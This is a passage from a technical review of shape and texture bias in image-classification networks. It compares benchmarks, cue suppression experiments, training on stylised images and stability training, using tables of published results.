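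$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

The score is 1 if the network ranks the correct label first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture are measured separately, so a network can score well on both or badly on both. The following table compares these sensitivities with shape bias on cue-conflict images, as measured by Kim and colleagues with restricted labels.

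| Network | Shape bias (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 26.4 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Inception-V3 | 50.4 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 20.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

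BagNet-9 scores close to zero on shape, as expected, because it cannot combine patches into an outline. The last two rows show that shape bias can be misleading. A modern training recipe, with many more passes over the training data and heavier augmentation, raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83, while its shape bias fell slightly. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors, more than tripled shape bias, but the resulting network was worse than the standard one at recognising both shape and texture pictures.

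Shape bias can also vary between trained copies of one architecture. AlexNet scores 26.4 per cent in the table but scored 42.9 per cent in the original experiment, which used different trained weights.

The standard ResNet-50 appears almost perfectly balanced between shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS, but this balance depends on the choice of classes, because the shape pictures and the texture pictures come from different classes. If the ten texture classes were easier, texture sensitivity would rise for every network. It is therefore safer to compare two networks on the same cue than two cues within one network. The benchmark measures how well a network can use a cue when no other is available, not which cue it follows when the two conflict, since no picture contains conflicting cues.

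To validate the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared 31 specially trained versions of ResNet-50 with a standard one. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five families, while cue-conflict images gave it only for the methods that distort texture.

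This is weaker support than it seems, because the expected results are assumptions about what each kind of training does. The agreement also disappeared when the researchers used classes without a distinctive shape or texture. On those classes, none of the four families significantly increased shape preference, and adversarial training had a significant effect.

### Removing one cue at a time

Texture and shape rarely conflict in ordinary photographs, where a cat's fur and outline both indicate a cat. To find out which cue a network relies on in such photographs, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday classes, most of which a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so accuracy on the unaltered photographs was about 95 per cent for the standard network and 97 per cent for people.

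They altered the photographs in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a grid of three by three squares and shuffled these.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a grid of six by six, so that each square was about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

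Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of class names rather than from icons, and could answer "not clear". The following figures give accuracy after each alteration as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
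| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. They attribute this reliance largely to training, because the modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept after local shuffling. But modern training does not always have this effect. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 were also trained for a long time with heavy augmentation, and both lost more than three quarters of their accuracy.

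The conclusion depends on the finer of the two grids. With the coarser grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy, slightly more than the 80 per cent it kept when texture was removed. The finer grid does not isolate local shape either, because it destroys both the overall outline and the arrangement of smaller parts.

Shuffling also adds straight edges between squares that do not match. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only them onto the unshuffled image. On an eight by eight grid, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54 per cent, and full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. The figures were 55 and 34 per cent for ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, and 91 and 35 per cent for ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt. The edges thus account for much of the loss in both ResNets, but for little of it in ConvNeXtV2. The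 added edges also interrupt some contours, so this control cannot completely separate the effect of adding edges from that of breaking contours.

An ordinary ResNet-50 may lose accuracy on shuffled images partly because it has never seen such images. The accuracy of BagNet-33 shows that a shuffled image still contains a lot of usable evidence, which ResNet-50 may fail to use. Its drop in accuracy would then exaggerate how much it depends on the correct arrangement in a normal photograph.

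The 16 broad classes probably make texture seem less important than it is for ImageNet as a whole. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 classes, the filter preserved an average of 62 per cent of each class's accuracy, and shuffling preserved 24 per cent. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of ImageNet's many dog breeds, was among the classes that lost the most accuracy under the filter. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88 per cent of classes. Exceptions such as corn, zebra and stone wall have a repeated pattern that remains after shuffling.

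### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields, using only crops and flips as augmentation. They rescaled the results so that 0 is chance accuracy and 1 is accuracy on unaltered images.

Networks trained on everyday photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling and little from removing texture or colour. Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which is consistent with the importance of colour for recognising skin conditions and stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest images that were already grey. Smoothing texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, and only a little on images of the retina and skin. On all five datasets of satellite and aerial images, smoothing texture reduced accuracy substantially, and shuffling did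 less harm than on everyday photographs.

This comparison is more reliable than the one between shape and texture because it applies the same filter to every domain. However, one filter setting may erase more useful detail from an aerial image, where objects are small, than from a close-up of a dog. The comparison still shows that the same architecture comes to rely on different cues when the task changes. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by their surface pattern, so training a network to ignore texture could remove evidence it needs to recognise them.

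### Matching the damage to shape and texture

A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering because it relies more on shape than on texture, or because shuffling is more destructive. Measurements by Burgert and colleagues suggest that shuffling is indeed more destructive. At representative settings, the bilateral filter left about half of an image's fine detail by their measures, whereas shuffling on the six by six grid left less than a fifth of its edge structure.

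Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that such measures cannot provide a common scale. As an example, they shift an image sideways by five pixels. The shift greatly lowers the measures of shape, which compare edges position by position, yet the object is as recognisable as before. They propose to measure instead how much harder it becomes to tell the classes apart. Their measure, the Semantic Degradation Index, involves the following steps:

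1. They divide each image into 21 overlapping regions, namely the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. In each region they measure the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations with wavelets, a fixed mathematical tool that involves no neural network.
2. From the unaltered images, they compute a space of at most 15 dimensions in which the 16 classes lie as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each class.
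3. They place the altered images in the same space and measure how well the classes remain separated.

Write z_i for the position of image i in this space, μ_k for the average position of the n_k images in class k, and μ for the average of all images. The separation of the classes is

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

The numerator grows when the classes lie far apart, and the denominator grows when the images within each class are scattered. The index is the share of this separation that an alteration removes:

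$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for instance, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues applied many strengths of each alteration to 800 photographs, selected by Burgert and colleagues' procedure, and compared the accuracy that networks retained at similar index values. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy when the alteration targeted texture than when it targeted shape. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture, contrary to the earlier study.

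But Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the method of comparison. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which softens edges along with fine detail. They weakened shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, instead of shuffling, which creates artificial edges and mixes the object with its background. The following table gives the percentage of accuracy that remained at one representative setting of each alteration, before any matching.

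| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |

Four of the five networks lose more under blur even before matching by the index, so matching reverses the order only for EfficientNet. For the other four, the new alterations are enough to produce the apparent reversal.

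The two studies' figures for ResNet-50 also suggest that most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers disturb shape. When texture was weakened, accuracy was 80 per cent with the bilateral filter and 64 per cent with blur, a difference of about 15 points. When shape was weakened, accuracy was 28 per cent with fine shuffling and 72 per cent with distortion, a difference of about 45 points. These differences are approximate because the studies used different trained copies of the network. In line with this, Burgert and colleagues obtained similar patterns when they replaced their filter with Gaussian blur and rotated the squares of the grid instead of shuffling them.

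The two newer alterations, blur and grid distortion, also have weaknesses. Blur damages contours, so part of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape. They measured that the representative blur left only 57 per cent of the original agreement in edge direction and strength. Grid distortion moves contours but leaves neighbouring parts connected, so a distorted image of a dog may still show a recognisable head.

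The index may overstate how much information about the class an alteration removes. Jiang and colleagues fit the space to the same 800 images that define the clean separation, using up to 512 measurements per image. With so many measurements and so few images, the classes can look well separated partly by chance. Any alteration that moves images away from their original positions would then raise the index, even if it removed little information about the class. Three other measures of class separation gave broadly similar trends, so the result depends less on one formula. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, dataset and measurements they used.

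To isolate the effect of matching, researchers would have to compare the original filter with shuffling at equal values of the index. The present evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. Ordinary convolutional networks lose accuracy when either texture or shape is damaged, and which loss is greater depends on the type and severity of the damage.

### Missing texture and misleading texture

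None of these suppression tests changes the style of an image. A filter only removes fine detail, while style transfer replaces it with another picture's pattern. On all 1,000 classes, the ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept about 62 per cent of its accuracy after filtering. The standard ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues kept only about 10 per cent on Stylized-ImageNet. The two networks were trained separately, and the first figure is an average over classes, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

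A network can therefore classify images fairly well without texture and still fail when a new texture replaces the old one. The filtered image contains less evidence, but what remains still points to the right class. The stylised image contains a strong pattern from an unrelated painting, which may push the network towards the wrong class.

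## Training on stylised images

The simplest way to prepare a network for changes of style is to stylise some of its training images and keep their labels. The training routine stays the same. For each image, the cross-entropy loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, write the loss for a photograph x with label y and its copy T(x, s) in style s as

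$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(T(x, s)), y)\big]$$

where f is the network. This loss never compares the two predictions with each other. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the photograph and 0.6 on the stylised copy has a loss of 0.31, and so does a network that gives it about 0.73 on both. A consistency loss would favour the network with equal predictions. To show that such a loss is useful, researchers have to compare it with plain training on the same stylised images, because the images alone may produce most of the gain.

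### Stylized-ImageNet as training data

Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet alone for 60 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained another for 45 epochs on the stylised images and the original photographs combined into one dataset. They then fine-tuned a copy of this second network on photographs only for 60 more epochs. All three networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which worked better than starting from scratch.

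The table compares them with a standard ResNet-50. The detection score measures how well an object detector that uses the network finds objects in the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. Mean corruption error is the only column in which lower is better.

| Training data | Top-1 accuracy on photographs (%) | Top-5 accuracy on photographs (%) | Mean corruption error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
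| Photographs | 76.1 | 92.9 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2 | 82.6 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 92.1 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Training only on stylised images raised shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent but lowered top-1 accuracy on photographs by 16 points. Errors on Gaussian noise fell from 79.8 to 71.2 on the AlexNet-relative scale, while errors on JPEG compression rose from 76.8 to 89.3 and errors on changed brightness from 56.6 to 79.0. These increases come partly from the network's lower accuracy on clean photographs, which raises its error on every corruption. Since its mean corruption error was almost the same as the standard network's, the corruptions must have reduced its accuracy less, on average, than they reduced the standard network's.

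Joint training reduced the errors on 13 of the 15 corruptions, slightly increased them on zoom blur and brightness, and lowered accuracy on photographs by only 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on photographs recovered that loss and produced the best detection score, but it also removed about 60 per cent of the gain on corruptions. The most accurate network on photographs is therefore not the most robust one, and reporting the accuracy of one with the robustness of the other would overstate what stylised training achieves. Geirhos and colleagues give no accuracy on stylised images for the two networks trained on both datasets, so their results do not show how much tolerance of new styles a network keeps when it remains accurate on photographs.

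Features learned on stylised images seem to transfer to photographs much better than the reverse. The network trained on stylised images reached 82.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on photographs, while the standard network reached 16.4 per cent on stylised images. The comparison is uneven because the network trained on stylised images started from ImageNet weights, but 60 epochs of stylised training can largely overwrite them. BagNet-9, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, started from weights that gave 70.0 per cent on photographs and fell to 10.9 per cent after this training.

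### Labelling both the shape and the texture

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, stylise each training photograph with another training photograph instead of a painting, so that the texture also belongs to an ImageNet class. If y_s is the label of the image that supplies the shape and y_t that of the image that supplies the texture, the label of the combined image is

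$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

"Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training" labels each stylised image with two classes, giving weight γ to the class that supplies the shape and 1 − γ to the class that supplies the texture. It uses γ = 0.8, so an image of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon is labelled 80 per cent chimpanzee and 20 per cent lemon. This is meant to make the network learn both cues, since it needs texture to tell a lemon from an orange.

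Two other choices make this training gentler than that of Geirhos and colleagues. Li and colleagues set the stylisation strength to 0.5 instead of 1, and they use separate batch normalisation layers for photographs and stylised images, with the same filters for both. Each batch normalisation layer keeps averages of its batch statistics for use after training. At test time the network uses the layers for photographs.

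| Network and training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Mean corruption error | Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4 | 75.0 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, debiased | 76.9 | 67.5 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-101, standard | 78.0 | 69.8 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-101, debiased | 78.9 | 62.2 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 78.6 | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-152, debiased | 79.8 | 58.9 | 22.4 |

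Debiased training processes twice as many images per epoch, so Li and colleagues also ran standard training for twice as long. Accuracy on photographs did not change in the two smaller networks but rose by 0.5 points in ResNet-152, which accounts for nearly half of that network's gain from debiased training. They report no results on corrupted images for the longer training.

ResNet-50 improved by 7.5 points on corruptions, almost the same as the 7.4 points that Geirhos and colleagues obtained by joint training, but it also gained slightly on photographs instead of losing accuracy. The double label can explain only part of this, because ResNet-50 still scored 76.2 per cent on photographs, hardly less than with standard training, when Li and colleagues labelled the same combined images by shape alone. On ImageNet-Sketch, it scored 23.8 per cent with standard training, 27.9 with shape labels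 and 28.4 with both labels. The corresponding scores on ImageNet-R were 36.2, 40.6 and 40.8. Nearly all of the gain on drawings and other renditions therefore comes from the stylised images. The texture label mainly helps on photographs and on a test of recognising materials, where accuracy rose from 73.3 per cent with shape labels to 75.8 with both.

The debiased ResNet-50 classifies only 17.4 per cent of Stylized-ImageNet correctly, whereas the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on that dataset classifies 56.2 per cent correctly. The lower score may understate what the debiased filters can do, because the test uses normalisation layers that never processed a stylised image. Hermann and colleagues scored nearly as high, at 15.1 per cent, without using any stylised images, though their method reduced accuracy on photographs by several points.

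A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images in many different ways, did better still. Li and colleagues list its accuracy as 21.2 per cent on Stylized-ImageNet and 75.8 per cent on photographs, and its mean corruption error as 53.6.

### Whether greater use of shape explains the gain

Geirhos and colleagues attributed their networks' robustness to shape bias. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. But stylisation increases both shape bias and the variety of the training images, and either change could improve robustness.

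Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two with edge images. They passed each training photograph through an edge-detection network and turned the result into white lines on black, which keeps the outlines of objects and removes their texture without adding any style. They also stylised these edge images with paintings, and averaged each stylised edge image with the original photograph to make an overlay.

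The main tests used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes, with about 26,000 training photographs. Each network trained for 75 epochs on one kind of altered image, then for 75 more on altered images and photographs together. All the networks classified about 87 per cent of clean photographs correctly, so differences in accuracy on corrupted images do not simply reflect differences in accuracy on clean ones. The middle columns show the number of answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the last shows average accuracy over the 15 common corruptions at all severities.

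| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge images | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge images | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge images, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Overlay of photographs and stylised edges | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge images gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs but was less robust than the network trained only on photographs. The overlay network gave only 22 shape answers but had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong data augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

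The training favoured the stylised photographs over the edge images. In the second half of training, when the networks trained on altered images and photographs together, Mummadi and colleagues multiplied the loss on all edge images by 0.01, because these images otherwise reduced accuracy on photographs. The edge images therefore had little influence in that half. However, the stylised edge images were subject to the same factor and still gave almost ten points more than plain edges.

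A further comparison, with the larger network DenseNet-121, isolates the effect of style even better. Training on photographs overlaid with plain edges gave 65.0 per cent on corruptions, close to the 62.7 per cent from training only on photographs. Training on photographs overlaid with stylised edges gave 79.0 per cent. The outlines are the same in both overlays, so the difference must come from the added style.

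Similar patterns appeared in ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation. They also appeared with 200 classes, where the network trained on stylised photographs had 52.4 per cent accuracy on corrupted images. Training it on edge images beforehand raised its number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered this accuracy to 47.7 per cent. None of these experiments used all 1,000 classes.

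### Tuning only the normalisation layers

Stylised training may work by changing how much weight the network gives to features it already has, rather than by teaching it about shape. Mummadi and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. After each normalisation, the network multiplies every channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. They froze all the filters, trained only these scales and shifts on photographs with one type of corruption, and then measured accuracy on the same type of corruption.

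Accuracy on speckle noise rose from 61.3 to 82.7 per cent, on Gaussian blur from 43.0 to 77.3 and on frost from 66.6 to 81.0. The network was trained on the corruption it was tested on, so these figures do not measure robustness to unknown corruptions, and Mummadi and colleagues do not propose the procedure as a defence.

They tuned the scales and shifts on stylised images too. Accuracy on stylised validation images rose from 42.0 to 68.0 per cent, and shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130, compared with 144 after full training on stylised images. Filters learned from ordinary photographs are therefore nearly enough to produce the increase in shape answers. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that the last feature map of an ordinary network already contains much usable shape information.

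Mummadi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ordinary networks learn robust features but give them little weight. This is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the experiment. A new scale and shift in an early layer changes the input of every later filter, so the tuned network can also compute features that the original lacked. The result shows that a network can adapt to a style by rescaling and shifting its channels, the same kind of change that AdaIN makes to impose a style.

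### Corruptions that damage shape

Shape can also be the less reliable cue. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet. For the shape-biased network, they replaced half the training images with edge drawings or maps that highlight the non-repeating parts of an image. For the texture-biased network, they replaced half with shuffled patches. They used no style transfer, so the experiment tests reliance on shape rather than stylised training itself.

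The shape-biased network was more accurate on average over the 15 common corruptions, at 45.6 per cent against 41.3 for the texture-biased network. It had a clear advantage on Gaussian noise (32.1 against 23.4 per cent) and frost (46.4 against 33.9). The texture-biased network did better on all four types of blur and on elastic transformation, which bends the image. Its lead was 6.6 points on zoom blur and 3.9 on elastic transformation, but only 0.3 on defocus blur. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that blurring and bending change shapes more than textures. They include no network trained on unaltered images in this comparison, so it does not show whether either kind of training improved robustness to blur.

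The networks of Geirhos and colleagues fit this pattern only in part. Training on stylised images alone increased errors on defocus, motion and zoom blur but reduced them on glass blur and elastic transformation. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may also be weak on blur because they come to depend on the fine detail and sharp edges that paintings add to the training images.

Qiu and colleagues repeated their comparison with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple operations to an image and blends the results. With only colour operations, it gave 58.1 per cent on corruptions. With only shifts, shears and rotations, it gave 55.4 per cent but was again better on every blur and on elastic transformation, by 14 points on zoom blur. They regard the spatial operations as training in texture. A simpler possibility is that the network became robust to blur by training on something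 similar, since a blend of shifted and rotated copies of one picture looks blurred.

The value of shape also depends on the class. Qiu and colleagues trained and tested networks on either shape images or shuffled patches alone. The networks classified animals more accurately from patches (74 per cent, against 69 from shapes) and artefacts more accurately from shapes (71 per cent, against 62 from patches). Corruptions lowered all the scores but did not change which cue worked better. Training that makes texture useless therefore removes the cue that works better for animals, and many ImageNet classes are animals.

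### Patterns that people cannot see

Some of the robustness gained by training on stylised images may not come from their visible style. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify either seven kinds of object in PACS or ten materials, such as wood and glass, in a dataset they call Materials. They trained each network on photographs and one stylised copy of each photograph. They compared AdaIN with SACL, a style transfer method that trains a separate model for each artist.

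On Materials, accuracy on noisy images was 43.7 per cent after training on photographs alone, 47.3 with AdaIN copies and 61.9 with SACL copies. Lin and colleagues then removed the highest spatial frequencies from the SACL images, detail so fine that the images look the same at a glance without it. Accuracy on noisy images fell to 45.8 per cent, so almost nine tenths of the gain had come from a pattern that a person would not notice, probably an artefact of the decoder that produces the pixels. On PACS, the same filter removed about a third of the gain. It hardly changed robustness to blur, weather and digital effects on either dataset.

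Better robustness to noise after stylised training therefore does not show that the network has learned to ignore artistic style. Lin and colleagues did not apply the filter to AdaIN images, but AdaIN also uses a decoder, so it could have a similar effect. Training on the decoder's unstylised reconstructions would test this.

The gains on corrupted images also came with losses on ordinary photographs from other collections. On 350 photographs from a new collection, Lin and colleagues' object classifiers were 82.6 per cent accurate after training on photographs alone and 77.4 per cent accurate after adding SACL copies, a difference of 18 photographs. For materials, also tested on a new collection, the figures were 41.3 and 34.5 per cent. Adding AdaIN copies reduced accuracy on both collections too. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to viewpoints and lighting conditions because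 each copy repeats those of the original photograph, but they did not test this explanation.

Real paintings had the opposite effect. When Lin and colleagues added them to the training photographs in place of stylised copies, and gave the network a separate final classifier for paintings, accuracy on the new photographs rose to 85.4 per cent for objects and 43.9 per cent for materials. Unlike stylised copies, paintings add new scenes as well as new styles.

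### Which images to use as styles

Most studies use paintings as style images, but photographs may work equally well. Lin and colleagues used AdaIN, ETNet and TPFR to stylise training photographs with either paintings or other training photographs. Using photographs as styles improved robustness to corruptions on both PACS and the much larger Materials dataset. On Materials, photographs worked about as well as paintings. Mummadi and colleagues also found that styles from other ImageNet photographs were nearly as effective as those from paintings.

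Lin and colleagues suspected that the difference between the content image and the style image matters more than artistic style. To test this, they used only style photographs from the same class as the content photograph, so a picture of wood could take its style only from other pictures of wood. This reduced the gains with AdaIN and ETNet but changed them little with TPFR, whose decoder was trained to make its output look like a painting and may add painterly patterns whatever the style image is.

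If a larger difference in style is better, the size of that difference should predict how much robustness improves. Lin and colleagues measured it on PACS as the distance between the Gram matrices of ResNet-18 features for each photograph and its stylised copy.

| Method | Painting as style | Any photograph as style | Photograph of the same class as style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
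| ETNet | 2.33 | 2.13 | 1.81 |
| TPFR | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.27 |

Within each method, photographs of the same class changed the style least, as expected. Between methods, the Gram-matrix distance predicted robustness poorly. ETNet altered the images most, but AdaIN improved robustness more. A large distance can come from useful variety or from damage to the content. The result shows that more style change is not always better, but a comparison of only three methods cannot rule out a weaker relationship.

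### The number of styles

In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of styles. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, so their results may not carry over to whole-image classification. They trained the networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on three collections of real street photographs. The score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes and the three collections.

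Earlier work on this task had used 8 or 15 styles. Stylising images with AdaIN and 15 paintings helped a ResNet-18, but randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue helped about as much with far less computation. Eisenhardt and colleagues then made three stylised versions of each image from the same 15 paintings, which improved the score. Making one version of each image from a pool of 10,000 paintings improved it more, to 32.5, which was clearly better than the colour changes achieved.

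With pools of 10,000 paintings, texture complexity made no measurable difference. The low-, medium- and high-complexity pools gave results of 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2. An earlier study recommended selecting paintings by texture complexity, which may still matter when there are only 15.

The source of the styles did matter. Paintings gave better results than images from the game or photographs from the real test collections, even though those photographs bring the training images closer to the test images in colour and texture. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that photographs can replace paintings. The two results are consistent if the benefit comes from variety, because street scenes resemble one another far more than photographs of ten different materials do.

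### How many images to stylise

In most experiments, training on a mixture of stylised and unstylised images works better than training on either alone. Geirhos and colleagues got a lower corruption error by training on both datasets than by training on one. Mummadi and colleagues overlaid photographs with stylised edges and varied the weight of the photograph. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at intermediate weights.

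Siedel and colleagues examined the share of stylised images more closely when classifying small images. They added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data of a small convolutional network and stylised some of them with AdaIN, using styles from 1,000 paintings. Unlike in Stylized-ImageNet, an image could receive a new style in every epoch.

Siedel and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic images to stylise differed between datasets. On CIFAR-100, where 70 per cent of the training images were synthetic, accuracy on clean and corrupted images peaked when they stylised 40 to 50 per cent of the synthetic images. On TinyImageNet, with synthetic images only, robustness was highest when they stylised all of them.

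Stylising the synthetic images helped more than stylising the real ones. Siedel and colleagues had expected this because generated images tend to have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and stylisation replaces the textures. The stylised images were better training data despite a much larger Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs.

Siedel and colleagues' best combinations, which also included simple random alterations of the images, reached 93.5 per cent accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, 74.9 per cent on those from CIFAR-100 and 50.9 per cent on those from TinyImageNet. They report these as the best results so far on these benchmarks. The figures measure the whole combination, so they do not show how much stylisation contributed, and none is for stylised test images.

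In Eisenhardt and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, using unstylised originals for 20 per cent of the images raised the score from 32.5 to 33.0. Using three stylised versions of each image instead of one raised it from 32.5 to 32.9. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 between repeated runs, so neither gain is certain on its own. Combining the two methods gave 33.8, and adding colour changes raised the score to 34.4.

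With the larger ResNet-50, this full recipe raised the score from 24.8 to 39.5. GTR, an earlier method, scored 35.2. It uses 15 styles, trains on three altered versions of each image and adds a consistency loss. With ResNet-101, the full recipe scored 41.4 and GTR scored 40.8. These results show that a consistency method can look better when compared with training on a few fixed styles than when compared with training on well-chosen stylised data. They do not show that the consistency loss is useless, because the two methods also differ in the number of styles.

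## Consistency of predictions

Output consistency adds a loss term that increases with the difference between the class probabilities a network predicts for two versions of the same image. Plain training on stylised images does not include this comparison.

### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted to protect networks against compression, resizing and cropping, which people hardly notice. In one example, a network's score for "fox" was 27 per cent in one video frame and 63 per cent in the next, although the frames looked the same.

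For each training image x, they make a copy x′ by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel. With f for the network's output, the loss is

$$L = L_0(x) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and it uses only the clean image. D measures how far the two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of this second term. For classification, with p for the class probabilities on the clean image and p′ for those on the copy,

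$$D(p, p') = -\sum_j p_j \log p'_j$$

Zheng and colleagues call this the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

Their formula actually equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so it also favours confident predictions on clean images. Later studies use the KL divergence alone, which is zero when the two predictions are equal.

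A network that searches for similar images has no classes to predict. It outputs an embedding, a short list of numbers that should be close together for similar images. Here Zheng and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the two embeddings:

$$D = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

Data augmentation also computes the classification loss on the noisy copy, so it trains the network to give the copy its correct label, whereas stability training only trains the network to match its prediction on the original. The difference is small when the network is already confident. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.6 on the copy, the stability term is 0.515 and the classification loss on the copy would be 0.511. Stability training therefore resembles training on both clean images and noisy copies late in training, with a separate weight for the copies. The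 methods differ more on images that the network classifies with little confidence, because stability training then uses an uncertain prediction as the copy's target instead of a definite label.

Zheng and colleagues separated the two terms because ordinary augmentation with noise had made their image-search network perform worse. They tested the network on 14,000 triplets of images, asking it to judge which of two images was more like the third. Its score was the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. The network scored 7,312 when trained without noise, 6,300 and 5,065 when trained with increasingly strong noise, and 7,368 with stability training.

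On ImageNet, stability training barely changed an Inception network's top-1 accuracy on clean photographs, from 77.8 to 77.9 per cent, but raised it from 61.1 to 67.9 per cent on heavily compressed ones. The experiment did not include a network trained on noisy images without the consistency term, so the gain may come from the noise rather than from that term.

### Whether Gaussian noise is enough

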